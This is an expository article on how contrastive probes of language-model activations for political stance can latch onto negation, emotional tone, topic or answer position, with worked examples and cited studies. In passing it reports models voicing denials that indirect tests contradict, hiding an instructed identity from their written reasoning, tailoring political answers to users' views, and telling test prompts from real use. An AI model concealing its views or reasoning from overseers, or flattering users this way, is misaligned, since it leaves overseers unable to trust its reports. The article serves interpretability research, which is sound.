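# Surface-feature confounds in contrastive opinion probes: negation, sentiment, topic and answer position

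## What is a contrastive opinion probe, and how can it be right for the wrong reason?

A contrastive opinion probe is a simple classifier that turns the numbers a language model computes while processing a text into a score for one side of an issue or the other. Researchers train the probe on contrast pairs. Each pair has one statement for a proposal and one against it, and ideally the two differ in nothing else. Researchers hope the probe will detect a stance (being for or against the proposal) that the model does not state in its answers.

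For the proposal that a city should cap rents, the obvious pair is "The city should cap rents" and "The city should not cap rents". The two sentences differ in stance, but also in the word "not". A classifier that detects only "not" will sort this pair, and a thousand pairs like it, without error. The word is then a confound, a feature that varies with the property of interest in the data, so that a probe can use it instead. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from probes for truth or sentiment, which researchers build in the same way, and applying it to opinion probes takes some care.

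### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, using that token's vector and those of the tokens before it, and adds the update to the token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is its activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) study the model LLaMA3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. They use the activations after layer 12 because those of true and false statements are furthest apart there.

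A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant that sets the threshold. The weights also define a direction in the space of all activations, and a text scores higher the further its activation lies along it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the wider family as classifiers that predict some property from a model's intermediate representations, and warns that good accuracy only establishes a correlation. It doesn't show whether the model uses the property, or how much the classifier has memorised. Researchers try to measure memorisation with selectivity, the gap in accuracy between the real labels and arbitrary ones.

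### Why not ask the model?

Asking is cheaper, but assistants are awkward respondents. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, had scripted users put questions to six deployed systems across 7,500 conversations. On whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5 declined to give a view of its own in 7 percent of answers, and the other five systems declined in 76 to 100 percent. (Timoneda counts an answer that sets out both sides and endorses neither as declining, which seems right for this purpose.)

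When the models did answer, their answers shifted toward the user's views. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's averages ranged from 8.40 for liberal users to 4.82 for conservative ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered far less often, and its averages ranged from 8.21 to 0.09. A single average over all users hides these differences. It can be 5 for a system that always gives a middling answer, one that mirrors each user's views, or one that always refuses, if refusals are scored at the midpoint.

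*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates two triggers for such shifts, a label for the kind of voter the user is and an opinion the user states. Across 13 models and 450 policy dilemmas, a model that shifted easily in response to one trigger did not necessarily do so in response to the other.

Models may also reveal indirectly what they deny when asked directly. In a list experiment, which survey researchers devised for sensitive subjects, respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half of them see a list with one sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with that statement. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran this experiment on three models, 100 times with the extra statement and 100 times without. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered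 no when asked directly whether torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified, yet its average count rose for all four. Adding an obviously false filler statement did not raise the count.

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers does not help much either. In an experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model impersonated a political partisan, and that identity appeared in its reasoning between 18 and 89 percent of the time. When the model was instructed to hide the identity, the figure fell to zero, but the identity still shifted its answers to a political questionnaire.

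These are reasons not to rely on a model's answers, but there is less evidence that its activations hold anything better. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name the party of a member of the US Congress from a single tweet, and the model got 64.4 percent right. A linear probe on the same model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.945. (AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random item of one class above a random item of the other; 0.5 is chance.) Accuracy and AUROC are different scales, so the difference between the two numbers doesn't measure how much the model knows but leaves out of its answers. Still, the activations clearly carry party information that the model uses poorly when it answers.

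### The recipe

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes the general procedure as designing stimuli, collecting activations and constructing a linear model. For opinions, this takes four steps.

1. Write pro and con statements in pairs. Zou and colleagues typically find 5 to 128 stimuli enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which looks for a direction separating test prompts from real use, makes do with 16 pairs. At the other end, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, collected about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements on 17 topics.
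2. Feed the model one statement at a time and record the activation of the last token at one chosen layer. Since each token's vector draws only on what came before, the last token is the only one that can cover the whole statement.
3. Fit a direction w that points from con to pro.
4. For a new text, record the activation at the same place and compute the score.

The second step involves more choices than it seems to. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the activation at the full stop. When they read it at the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. In *Evaluation Awareness*, reading at the last token worked for five of six models. For the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe separated the classes only in the first few layers and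 was near chance after that, and the researchers added a version that averages over all tokens. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, find that truth directions change with the layer, the type of task and even the instructions in the prompt. If opinion directions behave similarly, a direction fitted at one layer and with one prompt format can't be assumed to work for others without testing.

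For the third step, the simplest formula is the difference of means. Average the activations of the pro statements, average those of the con statements, and subtract:

w = μ(pro) − μ(con)

Logistic regression instead treats the score as evidence for a probability,

p(pro) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

and searches for the w and b that minimise the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training statements, where y is 1 for pro and 0 for con. Practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights. A third option, the default for Zou and colleagues, is the first principal component of the pair differences, meaning the axis along which those differences vary most. Contrast-consistent search, a method that does without labels, also starts from contrast pairs.

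The difference of means and logistic regression can give different results. On Tam's tweets, the difference of means reached an AUROC of 0.715, against 0.945 for logistic regression at the same layer. Tam concludes that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. But the tweets are not paired, and wide variation in subject matter along the mean-difference axis could produce the same gap. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where the difference of means does better. If truth and an irrelevant feature lie along directions that are not perpendicular, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the irrelevant feature, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction.

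The best direction also depends on its purpose. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions for classifying texts with directions for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations as it writes to change its output. In every model tested, the direction that classified best was not the one that steered best, and steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means.

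### Four features that travel with stance

These formulas find whatever separates the two sets of statements, whether or not it has anything to do with rents or opinions. Besides stance, four surface features are especially likely to separate them: polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or contains a negation), valence (how positive or negative its emotional tone is), topic, and the position or letter of an answer option. For each feature, the table shows a confounded pair and a mismatched item, which combines stance and the surface feature in a way that the training pairs did not.

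| Feature | Pro item in training | Con item in training | Mismatched pro item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | The city should cap rents. | The city should not cap rents. | The city should not let landlords charge what they like. |
| Valence | A rent cap would be a wonderful relief. | A rent cap would be a dreadful mistake. | Rents are ruining families, and only a cap will end the misery. |
| Topic | Tenants need a rent cap to stay in their homes. | Builders need uncapped rents to finance new homes. | A rent cap would give builders steadier demand. |
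| Option position | "Should the city cap rents? (A) Yes (B) No", answered (A) | The same question, answered (B) | "Should the city cap rents? (A) No (B) Yes", answered (B) |

The topic row applies even though both sides of a contrast pair discuss the same proposal. People arguing for a rent cap tend to talk about tenants and people arguing against it about builders, so a probe can pick up on that difference as easily as on pro and con.

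### What subtraction cancels

It helps to write the activation of a statement as a sum of parts:

a = topic part + s·S + n·N + v·V + p·P + noise

The capital letters are directions in activation space, for stance, polarity, valence and option position. The small letters say how much of each the statement has. Now subtract the con statement of a pair from the pro statement:

a(pro) − a(con) = Δs·S + Δn·N + Δv·V + Δp·P + leftover noise

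where Δ stands for the difference between the two statements. If both have the same topic part, it drops out. This is the real advantage of working with pairs, and the difference of means inherits it, because averaging the pair differences gives the same vector as subtracting the two class averages. Everything that differs between the two sides stays in. Averaging over more pairs shrinks the noise, but it does nothing to a feature that differs the same way every time. If "not" sits on the con side in all 16 pairs, it will sit there in 16,000 pairs written to the same pattern.

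Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, build pairs that share a multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter. They write that holding the rest constant isolates the target behaviour while "canceling out other confounding variables". That is correct for whatever the pair holds constant, but the letter varies, and they observe that activations in this format always separate by "A" and "B". *Contrastive Projection* (2026) states more generally that a contrast between two items rarely isolates a single axis. It suggests averaging over several baselines that share the intended difference and vary in the others.

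The sum is a simplification, and probably a generous one. Bürger and colleagues fit a published relative of it to true and false statements:

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·q·t_P

Here μ is the mean for the topic, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and q is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. Because the last term multiplies t_P by both τ and q, t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. So "not" changes how truth is represented in the activation, beyond any component of its own that it adds. The same could happen with stance.

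The topic part cancels out of the direction w, but a new text has its own topic part, which raises or lowers the text's score unless that part is perpendicular to w.

### From 100 percent to zero

An invented example shows how badly a probe can fail even when each activation is exactly the sum of its features. The example has only two features and no noise. Stance s is +1/2 for pro statements and −1/2 for con statements. Polarity n is +1/2 for affirmative sentences and −1/2 for sentences with "not". The features lie on perpendicular axes, with strength 1 for stance and 3 for polarity, so each activation is the pair (s, 3n). In the training data, every con statement contains "not" and no pro statement does.

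The pro statements then all sit at (1/2, 3/2) and the con statements at (−1/2, −3/2). The difference of means is (1, 3). Multiplying it into a new activation (s, 3n) gives

score = 1·s + 3·3n = s + 9n

A positive score means pro. Polarity has a weight of 9 because its strength counts twice, once in setting the direction and once in the activation that the probe scores.

| Test item | s | n | Score | Verdict |
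|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, affirmative | +1/2 | +1/2 | +5 | pro, correct |
| Con, with "not" | −1/2 | −1/2 | −5 | con, correct |
| Pro, with "not" | +1/2 | −1/2 | −4 | con, wrong |
| Con, affirmative | −1/2 | +1/2 | +4 | pro, wrong |

The probe is right on 100 percent of items like those in training, 0 percent of mismatched items, and 50 percent of a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds. It detects the wrong feature without error, even though the 50 percent figure looks like guessing. AUROC would make the probe look better. Of the four comparisons between a pro and a con item in the balanced set, the pro item scores higher in three, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

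Testing on pairs held out from the training set would not catch this, because they share the pattern. Using another formula would not help either. With only two distinct points to separate, logistic regression with the usual penalty and the axis through the pair differences also give the direction (1, 3).

The direction a probe learns depends on which items are in the training set. With equal numbers of all four kinds, polarity averages out of both class means, the direction becomes (1, 0) and the score is s. The difference of means needs nearly balanced data to favor stance. If a share m of the statements on each side is mismatched, the score becomes s + 9(1 − 2m)n, and stance outweighs polarity only once m exceeds 4/9, about 44 percent. In this noiseless example, logistic regression without a penalty needs only a few mismatched items, because they rule out any direction that relies mainly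 on "not".

The probe would still rely on "not" if polarity were weaker than in this example, where it is three times as strong as stance. With polarity at strength k, the score is s + k²n, so for any k below 1 the probe gets even the mismatched items right. But its margin on those items is smaller, and realistic noise would lead to errors.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove more generally that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's features lie on their own axes and separate the classes perfectly. Their result applies to classifiers that maximise the margin between the classes, as logistic regression does on separable data after enough training. Such a classifier uses the correlated feature if that feature also separates the cases nearest the boundary, because this widens the margin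 even when accuracy cannot improve. One of their examples is negation in datasets where a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another.

A real test has produced numbers close to the invented ones. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) revisits an earlier result from the same project, in which a small network used a model's activations to pick which of two replies a person had preferred. The earlier test always put the preferred reply first, and the network was right in 94.9 percent of pairs. With the replies swapped, it was right in 19.2 percent, and a random mixture of the two orders would give 57.1 percent. When Kirin averages the network's score over both orders, which cancels any constant bias toward the first reply, accuracy is 64.7 percent. The network is nonlinear and predicts human preference between replies, not political opinion.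 The case is more worrying because the network had trained on replies in random order, so the flaw in the test set was enough on its own to produce the 94.9 percent figure.

### Whose opinion?

Even if a probe had none of these problems and tracked only stance, we would still have to specify whose stance it tracked. The sentence "The mayor wants to cap rents, and the mayor is wrong" expresses opposition to the cap but reports that the mayor supports it. It does not show what the model itself favours, if anything.

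Published political probes mostly concern the first two. Hu and colleagues describe detecting the model's "internal stance", but they compute a score for how left- or right-leaning the model takes an input sentence to be, which is the text's stance. Tam labels each tweet with its writer's party, so the tweets in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, wishes his followers a happy Festivus every December count as Republican although they take no side on anything. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) finds signal about human political preferences in activations beyond what the models' outputs reflect, and stresses that this does not imply that the models hold political beliefs.

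The recipe makes the model's own opinion hard to detect. A model presumably holds the same view on rent caps while processing the pro statement and the con statement, so subtraction removes that view along with the topic. Agreement, meaning whether a statement matches the model's view, could survive. On a single issue, however, agreement and the text's stance are the same variable up to a sign, because a model that favours the cap agrees with every pro statement and disagrees with every con statement. The two can be separated only across many issues, where the model favours some proposals and opposes others. Training a probe for agreement on such a set requires labels for which statements the model agrees with. Those labels would have to come from the model's answers, which the probe was supposed to replace, or from an indirect measure such as Chupilkin's list counts.

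## Is the probe reading the word "not"?

A short script can turn a thousand pro statements into con statements by adding "not", so that "Cannabis should be legal" becomes "Cannabis should not be legal". This holds nearly everything else constant, but every pair then has the same flaw as the rent-cap pair.

Writing the statements by hand reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Supporters of a proposal want something to happen and opponents mostly want it not to happen, so con statements tend to contain more negation. Other words can cause the same problem. If supporters always "support" and opponents always "oppose", or one side says "legal" and the other says "ban", a probe can sort the pairs by that one word. Such a probe is liable to misclassify "I am against the ban on cannabis", a pro statement that contains two typical con words.

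The experiments that isolate this problem use true and false statements. Negation is easier to study in these because adding "not" to a plain factual statement reliably flips its truth value.

### Facts with "not" in them

By 2023 several groups had built classifiers that seemed to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt one of these for LLaMA 30b, using a small neural network, which is more flexible than a linear probe. After training on affirmative statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, the networks classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such facts ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), they got 37 to 41 percent right.

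Scores below 50 percent are more informative than scores near it. A classifier that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same label, so it would classify the negation correctly only when it misclassified the original, which here is roughly 18 percent of the time. The networks scored between 18 and 50 percent, so "not" did change their output, but too little or too erratically.

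Levinstein and Herrmann then added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the scientific facts. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent. They concluded that the networks had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Its training data combined 550 negated statements with about 16,000 affirmative ones, so only about 3 percent contained a negation, far below the share of mismatched items that the rent-cap probe needed. A neural network on real activations differs from that probe, but 3 percent is still not much to learn from.

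### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes either on statements about which country a city is in or on those statements together with their negations, and then tested the probes on other datasets. The probes trained on both did better, mainly because they were more accurate on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. That could simply mean that a probe handles "not" better after training on some negated statements.

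Their other comparison is harder to attribute to the word "not", because the training statements don't contain it. They trained probes on statements of the form "x is larger than y", either alone or together with statements of the form "x is smaller than y". Adding the opposite statements again improved accuracy on other datasets, although those datasets look nothing like number comparisons. In the two larger models, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, the probes trained on both forms correctly classified more than 95 percent of the affirmative Spanish translations.

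Marks and Tegmark suggest that training a probe on statements and their opposites keeps it from relying on a feature that only correlates with truth. For city statements, that feature might be how closely the city and country are associated, as "Beijing" is with "China". An affirmative statement is true when the two go together, and a negated one is true when they don't, so a probe that detects association gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. When the training data includes both kinds, association no longer predicts the label and the probe has to use something else.

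The probability of a text can play the same role. LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Across the city statements, the probability the model gives a text correlates with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. Association and probability are presumably closely related, and a probe could be using either.

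The strength of the rival feature varies with layer and model size. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the city statements and their negations separate along opposite directions. These directions then become perpendicular, and they align in later layers. "Larger" and "smaller" statements separate along opposite directions in the 13B model but along a shared one in the 70B model. This evidence suggests that a stance probe is less reliable at an early layer or in a small model.

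A more accurate probe also doesn't necessarily give a better direction for steering. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to a model's activations to make it label false translations as true. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false translations like true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated city statements to the training data raised the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding the "smaller" statements cut it from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it had made the probes more accurate on those translations. They don't explain the drop, and nothing similar happened in the 70B model.

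### A general direction and one that flips

The formula of Bürger and colleagues, a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·q·t_P, gives the idea of a rival feature a precise form. (As before, τ is the sign for truth and q the sign for polarity.) For affirmative statements q = 1, so true statements sit at μ + (t_G + t_P) and false ones at μ − (t_G + t_P). For negated statements q = −1, and the sign of t_P changes. Each polarity therefore has its own truth direction:

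t_A = t_G + t_P (affirmative)

t_N = t_G − t_P (negated)

Adding and subtracting the two lines gives the parts back:

t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2

t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2

The general direction t_G is the average of the truth direction fitted on affirmative statements and the one fitted on negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P is half their difference.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds t_A. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus the average score of the false ones is then

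t_A · 2t_N = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true statements above false ones, but by a smaller margin than before. If the two vectors are equally long, the probe can't tell true statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

For the city statements, the product τ·q is +1 when the city is in the country and −1 when it is not, whether or not the statement is negated. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), and −1 for both statements that pair Paris with Japan. The direction t_P thus has the same pattern of signs as Marks and Tegmark's close association. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes truth with association because the two are the same variable in its training data.

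In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separates true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. Along t_P, the AUROC is close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The affirmative direction t_A doesn't separate the negated statements properly, but it doesn't reverse them either, as the formula predicts when t_G and t_P are about equally long.

The clearest reversal is in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, tested in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026). Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms, affirmative or negated and true or false, and tested the probe on held-out facts. The affirmative direction, t_A, had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, t_G, computed from the sum of t_A and t_N, reached 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, so they pointed partly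 in opposite directions. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this cosine implies that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

The lengths also matter for probes that use the first principal component of the pair differences. Suppose each pair has a true and a false statement of the same polarity, and half the pairs are negated. The difference of means is then t_G, because t_P averages out, but the first principal component lies along whichever of the two vectors is longer (again assuming that they are perpendicular). Vicidomini's leading axis in such mixed data had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that t_G came first. So the same balanced dataset can give a good probe when the direction is the difference of means and an association detector when it is the first principal component.

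The formula leaves out the effect of "not" on its own, because Bürger and colleagues compute μ separately for the affirmative and the negated statements on each topic, and μ absorbs any constant shift that comes with the word. The shift matters when a probe has to classify statements as true or false, because the two polarities need slightly different thresholds. Their classifier therefore adds a separate polarity direction, fitted to tell affirmative from negated statements, and reaches about 94 percent accuracy on topics outside its training data. On some datasets, most of the remaining errors come from the threshold, and AUROC computed within one polarity would not show them. On the affirmative city statements, t_G ranks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, yet the classifier still calls about 200 false statements true.

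### Weak models or badly trained probes?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis. They argue that the probes fail on negation when the model itself represents truth inconsistently, and that more capable models represent it more consistently. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics, then tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The probes generalized to negated statements on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upward, the kind of probe made little difference.

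The trend is hard to dismiss, and it fits what Marks and Tegmark saw when they went from 13B to 70B. But Bao and colleagues count a probe as carrying over if its AUROC is above 0.5, so their count includes rankings barely better than chance and doesn't measure how reliable the successes were.

A model can have a consistent truth direction even when a probe fails to carry over. Bürger and colleagues found a general direction in LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, although affirmative-only probes fail on some topics in both models. This is consistent with the formula, since a probe along t_A can fail completely while t_G is present.

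In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about truth more broadly. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. They conclude that poor transfer between two sets does not rule out a direction that works for both.

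They also offer a better way to compare directions than the ordinary cosine, which treats all dimensions alike even though activations barely vary along most of them. A cosine weighted by how much the test activations vary in each direction predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). Vicidomini's −0.415 is an ordinary cosine, so it is only a rough guide to how badly a probe will fail.

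It seems that the model determines the lengths of t_G and t_P, and the training data determine whether a probe mixes them. A more capable model makes bad training data less harmful. Good training data can make a probe work even in a mediocre model, if that model has t_G at all.

Newer evidence suggests that size is a poor stand-in for capability here. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models, which have had no training as assistants, with their finished versions. All had between 4 and 12 billion parameters. One of the tasks was to judge statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B ranked the true statements above the false ones perfectly in their own answers. The base version of OLMo 2 7B did so only weakly, and that of Apertus 1.5 8B tended to get the order backwards. (Both answered "False" to nearly everything,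 a response bias much like yes-saying in reverse, but Laubrock's measure depends only on the ranking.)

That measure is d′, a transformation of AUROC that is 0 at chance and negative when the ranking is reversed. Laubrock applied a probe trained on the affirmative city statements to the negated ones. In the two poorly performing base models, it scored −1.28 (OLMo 2) and −1.43 (Apertus), or AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. Laubrock interprets this as the probe's direction encoding whether the city and country match, regardless of the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, the same kind of probe scored +0.69 and +3.05, or AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98. So assistant training can change what a probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up, and results from a base model may not hold for the chat version.

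A probe trained and tested only on the negated statements separated true from false perfectly in every base model. This doesn't quite establish Laubrock's conclusion that the models had combined the fact with the negation and that some of their answers failed to use the result. A negated statement is true only when the city isn't in the country, so a probe could score just as well by detecting whether the two are associated and flipping the sign, without using "not". Only a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together, as in Bürger and colleagues' experiments, needs the combination of fact and negation.

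Laubrock also copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model to find where the improvement from fine-tuning arises. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the statement's tokens at layer 12 produced 82 percent of the improvement. In Apertus, doing this produced at most 23 percent at any layer, and most of the change was at the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. A probe that reads a bare statement, as most opinion probes do, might therefore benefit from fine-tuning in one model but hardly at all in another.

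### How models compute "not"

Models still handle negation unreliably, which gives us less reason to hope that a direction for "not" matters less than a direction for what the sentence means. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and the same question with "not". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did this in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 percent. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

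The effect of "not" on the activations is more important for probes. In Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the activation of each original question from that of its negated version, at the last token of the prompt. The differences pointed in much the same direction whatever the question was about, with an average cosine of 0.853 to their mean at layer 22. When they subtracted this shared direction from the activations of the negated prompts, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases, so the direction has a causal role in the model's answers.

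This is close to the worst case for a dataset of "should" and "should not" pairs. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other would cancel the topic but leave a large component that is nearly the same in every pair, at the token that probes usually read. Yoon and colleagues studied only questions where the model had changed its answer appropriately, so the size of the effect for opinion statements is unknown.

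Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give some grounds for optimism in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They tested six open-weight models on unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", checking whether the models preferred a correct ending to the one that fits without "not". The models chose correctly for 45 to 58 percent of the negated sentences and 92 to 97 percent of the plain ones. Yet in at least 95 percent of pairs, adding "not" shifted the odds toward the correct ending.

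Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process negation and found two mechanisms. The models build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. They also suppress the negated concept itself, though to a lesser extent. Errors on negated sentences come from attention in later layers, which promotes words that usually go with the concept regardless of "not". Disabling that attention raised accuracy on these sentences to between 64 and 69 percent, and the best layer to start disabling it from was always past the middle of the network.

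By analogy, a model might represent "should not be legal" as something close to "should be banned" in its middle layers, and a probe there could detect a real stance. In later layers, the associations of the word "legal" might dominate again. This is speculation from sentences about animals and gases, but it is easy to test by fitting the probe at several layers and comparing its scores on mismatched items. Many proposals also lack a clear opposite like "banned". "The city should not cap rents" leaves open what the city should do instead, so the model may have a less definite opposite to represent.

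### Stance by polarity

For cannabis, the four combinations of stance and polarity are easy to write. "Stance" here means the sentence's stance, not the model's.

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Pro legalisation | Cannabis should be legal. | Cannabis should not be banned. |
| Con legalisation | Cannabis should be banned. | Cannabis should not be legal. |

Each of the words "not", "legal" and "banned" occurs once on each side, so no single word reveals the stance. A weighted sum of the words, with a fixed number of points for each, always has an AUROC of 0.5 when the four cells have equal numbers. Its accuracy can still reach 75%, because a well-placed threshold can get three of the four cells right. A linear probe that does well on all four must be using something that the model computed by combining the words.

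Bürger and colleagues' formula carries over if we let s be +1 for pro and −1 for con, keep q for polarity, and put back the term for "not" on its own:

a ≈ μ + s·S + q·N + s·q·M

S is the stance direction we want. N is the direction for polarity, like the shared shift that Yoon and colleagues measured. M corresponds to t_P. The product s·q is +1 in both sentences that mention "legal" and −1 in both that mention "banned", so M encodes which outcome the sentence mentions.

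The choice of training pairs decides which of these a difference-of-means probe picks up. The table assumes that S, N and M are perpendicular.

| Training pairs | Direction found | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "legal" against "not legal" | S + N | "banned" and "not banned" come out on the wrong sides if N is longer than S |
| "legal" against "banned" | S + M | "not legal" outranks "not banned" in favour of legalisation if M is longer than S |
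| All four cells equally | S | Nothing that is due to polarity |

The rent-cap probe in the invented example failed as the top row describes, and the truth probes trained only on affirmative statements failed as the middle row describes. Dropping "not" and using opposite words instead therefore replaces one confound with another. Vicidomini's main truth pairs do avoid "not" and change a content word ("The Sun is a star" against "The Sun is a planet"), partly because "not" has a direction of its own and partly because an extra word shifts the position of every later token. These are good reasons, and they may be enough for a probe used only on affirmative sentences, but a stance probe used on ordinary argument will have to score many negated sentences too.

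Balancing the cells, the smallest case of a full factorial design, removes N and M from the difference of means, but it doesn't prove that the remaining difference reflects stance. If every proposal uses the words "legal" and "banned", the model may represent "not banned" as a familiar phrase, and the probe can learn to associate that phrase with pro. Varying the words (allow and forbid, keep and scrap, fund and cut) makes this less likely.

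None of the negation experiments above uses pro and con statements about a policy, so we can only infer how much of this holds for opinions. They don't show that stance has a general direction S, or how long S is compared with N and M. Stance should arguably be easier to find than truth, because the stance of "Cannabis should not be banned" is in the wording, while the truth of a claim about Bokaro depends on what the model has stored about Bokaro. But training gives a model far more occasions to determine whether a statement is true than whether it is for or against a particular proposal, and the model may not keep a single variable for stance.

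Negation also reverses opinions less reliably than facts. If "Bokaro is in China" is false, then "Bokaro is not in China" is true. But "I do not support legalisation" can come from an opponent or from someone with no view, and "Cannabis should not be banned" is a weaker endorsement than "Cannabis should be legal", since it leaves room for heavy restrictions. If negated statements are milder on average, statements with the same pro or con label will differ in strength depending on whether they are negated. A probe could then give negated pro statements lower scores because they express weaker support rather than because they contain "not". Human ratings of how strongly each statement takes its side would help distinguish these explanations.

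Finally, a sentence can contain "not" without being a negated claim. "Cannabis should be legal, not merely tolerated" is a pro statement whose main clause is affirmative. A probe that reacts to the word "not" should score it lower than "Cannabis should be legal", while a probe that reacts to the claim's polarity should score the two about the same. Sentences like this are easy to write, and the table's four cells can't be used to tell the two kinds of probe apart, because in them "not" appears in every negated claim and nowhere else.

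## Is the probe reading emotional tone?

A probe trained on warm pro statements and bitter con statements could easily misclassify sentences whose tone doesn't match their stance, even when the stance is obvious to readers. For example, "Torture leaves its victims broken, and only a ban will end the horror" supports a ban in grim words, while "Good news, everyone: we can beat this sugar tax and keep our lovely corner shops" opposes a tax in cheerful ones.

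Valence doesn't need a target, whereas a stance is always for or against some proposal. "I am happy" has a positive tone but takes no side. Valence is also harder to edit out of a sentence than the word "not", because it comes in degrees and many words contribute to it.

### Tone and stance in tweets

The best-known data on how far stance and sentiment overlap in human writing come from Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*. They collected 4,163 tweets on five targets, such as Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. For each tweet, at least eight people judged whether the writer supported or opposed the target. In a separate round, at least five people judged whether the tweet's language was positive or negative, without seeing the target.

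Mohammad and colleagues then tested how well they could guess a tweet's stance from its tone alone. For each target, they matched positive tone with support and negative tone with opposition, or the reverse, whichever scored better. The table compares this method with always guessing the most common stance and with a classifier trained on the tweets' words and letter sequences. The scores are F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, averaged over support and opposition (100 is perfect).

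| Target | Most common stance | Tone alone | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 42.1 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 42.1 | 34.3 | 42.4 |
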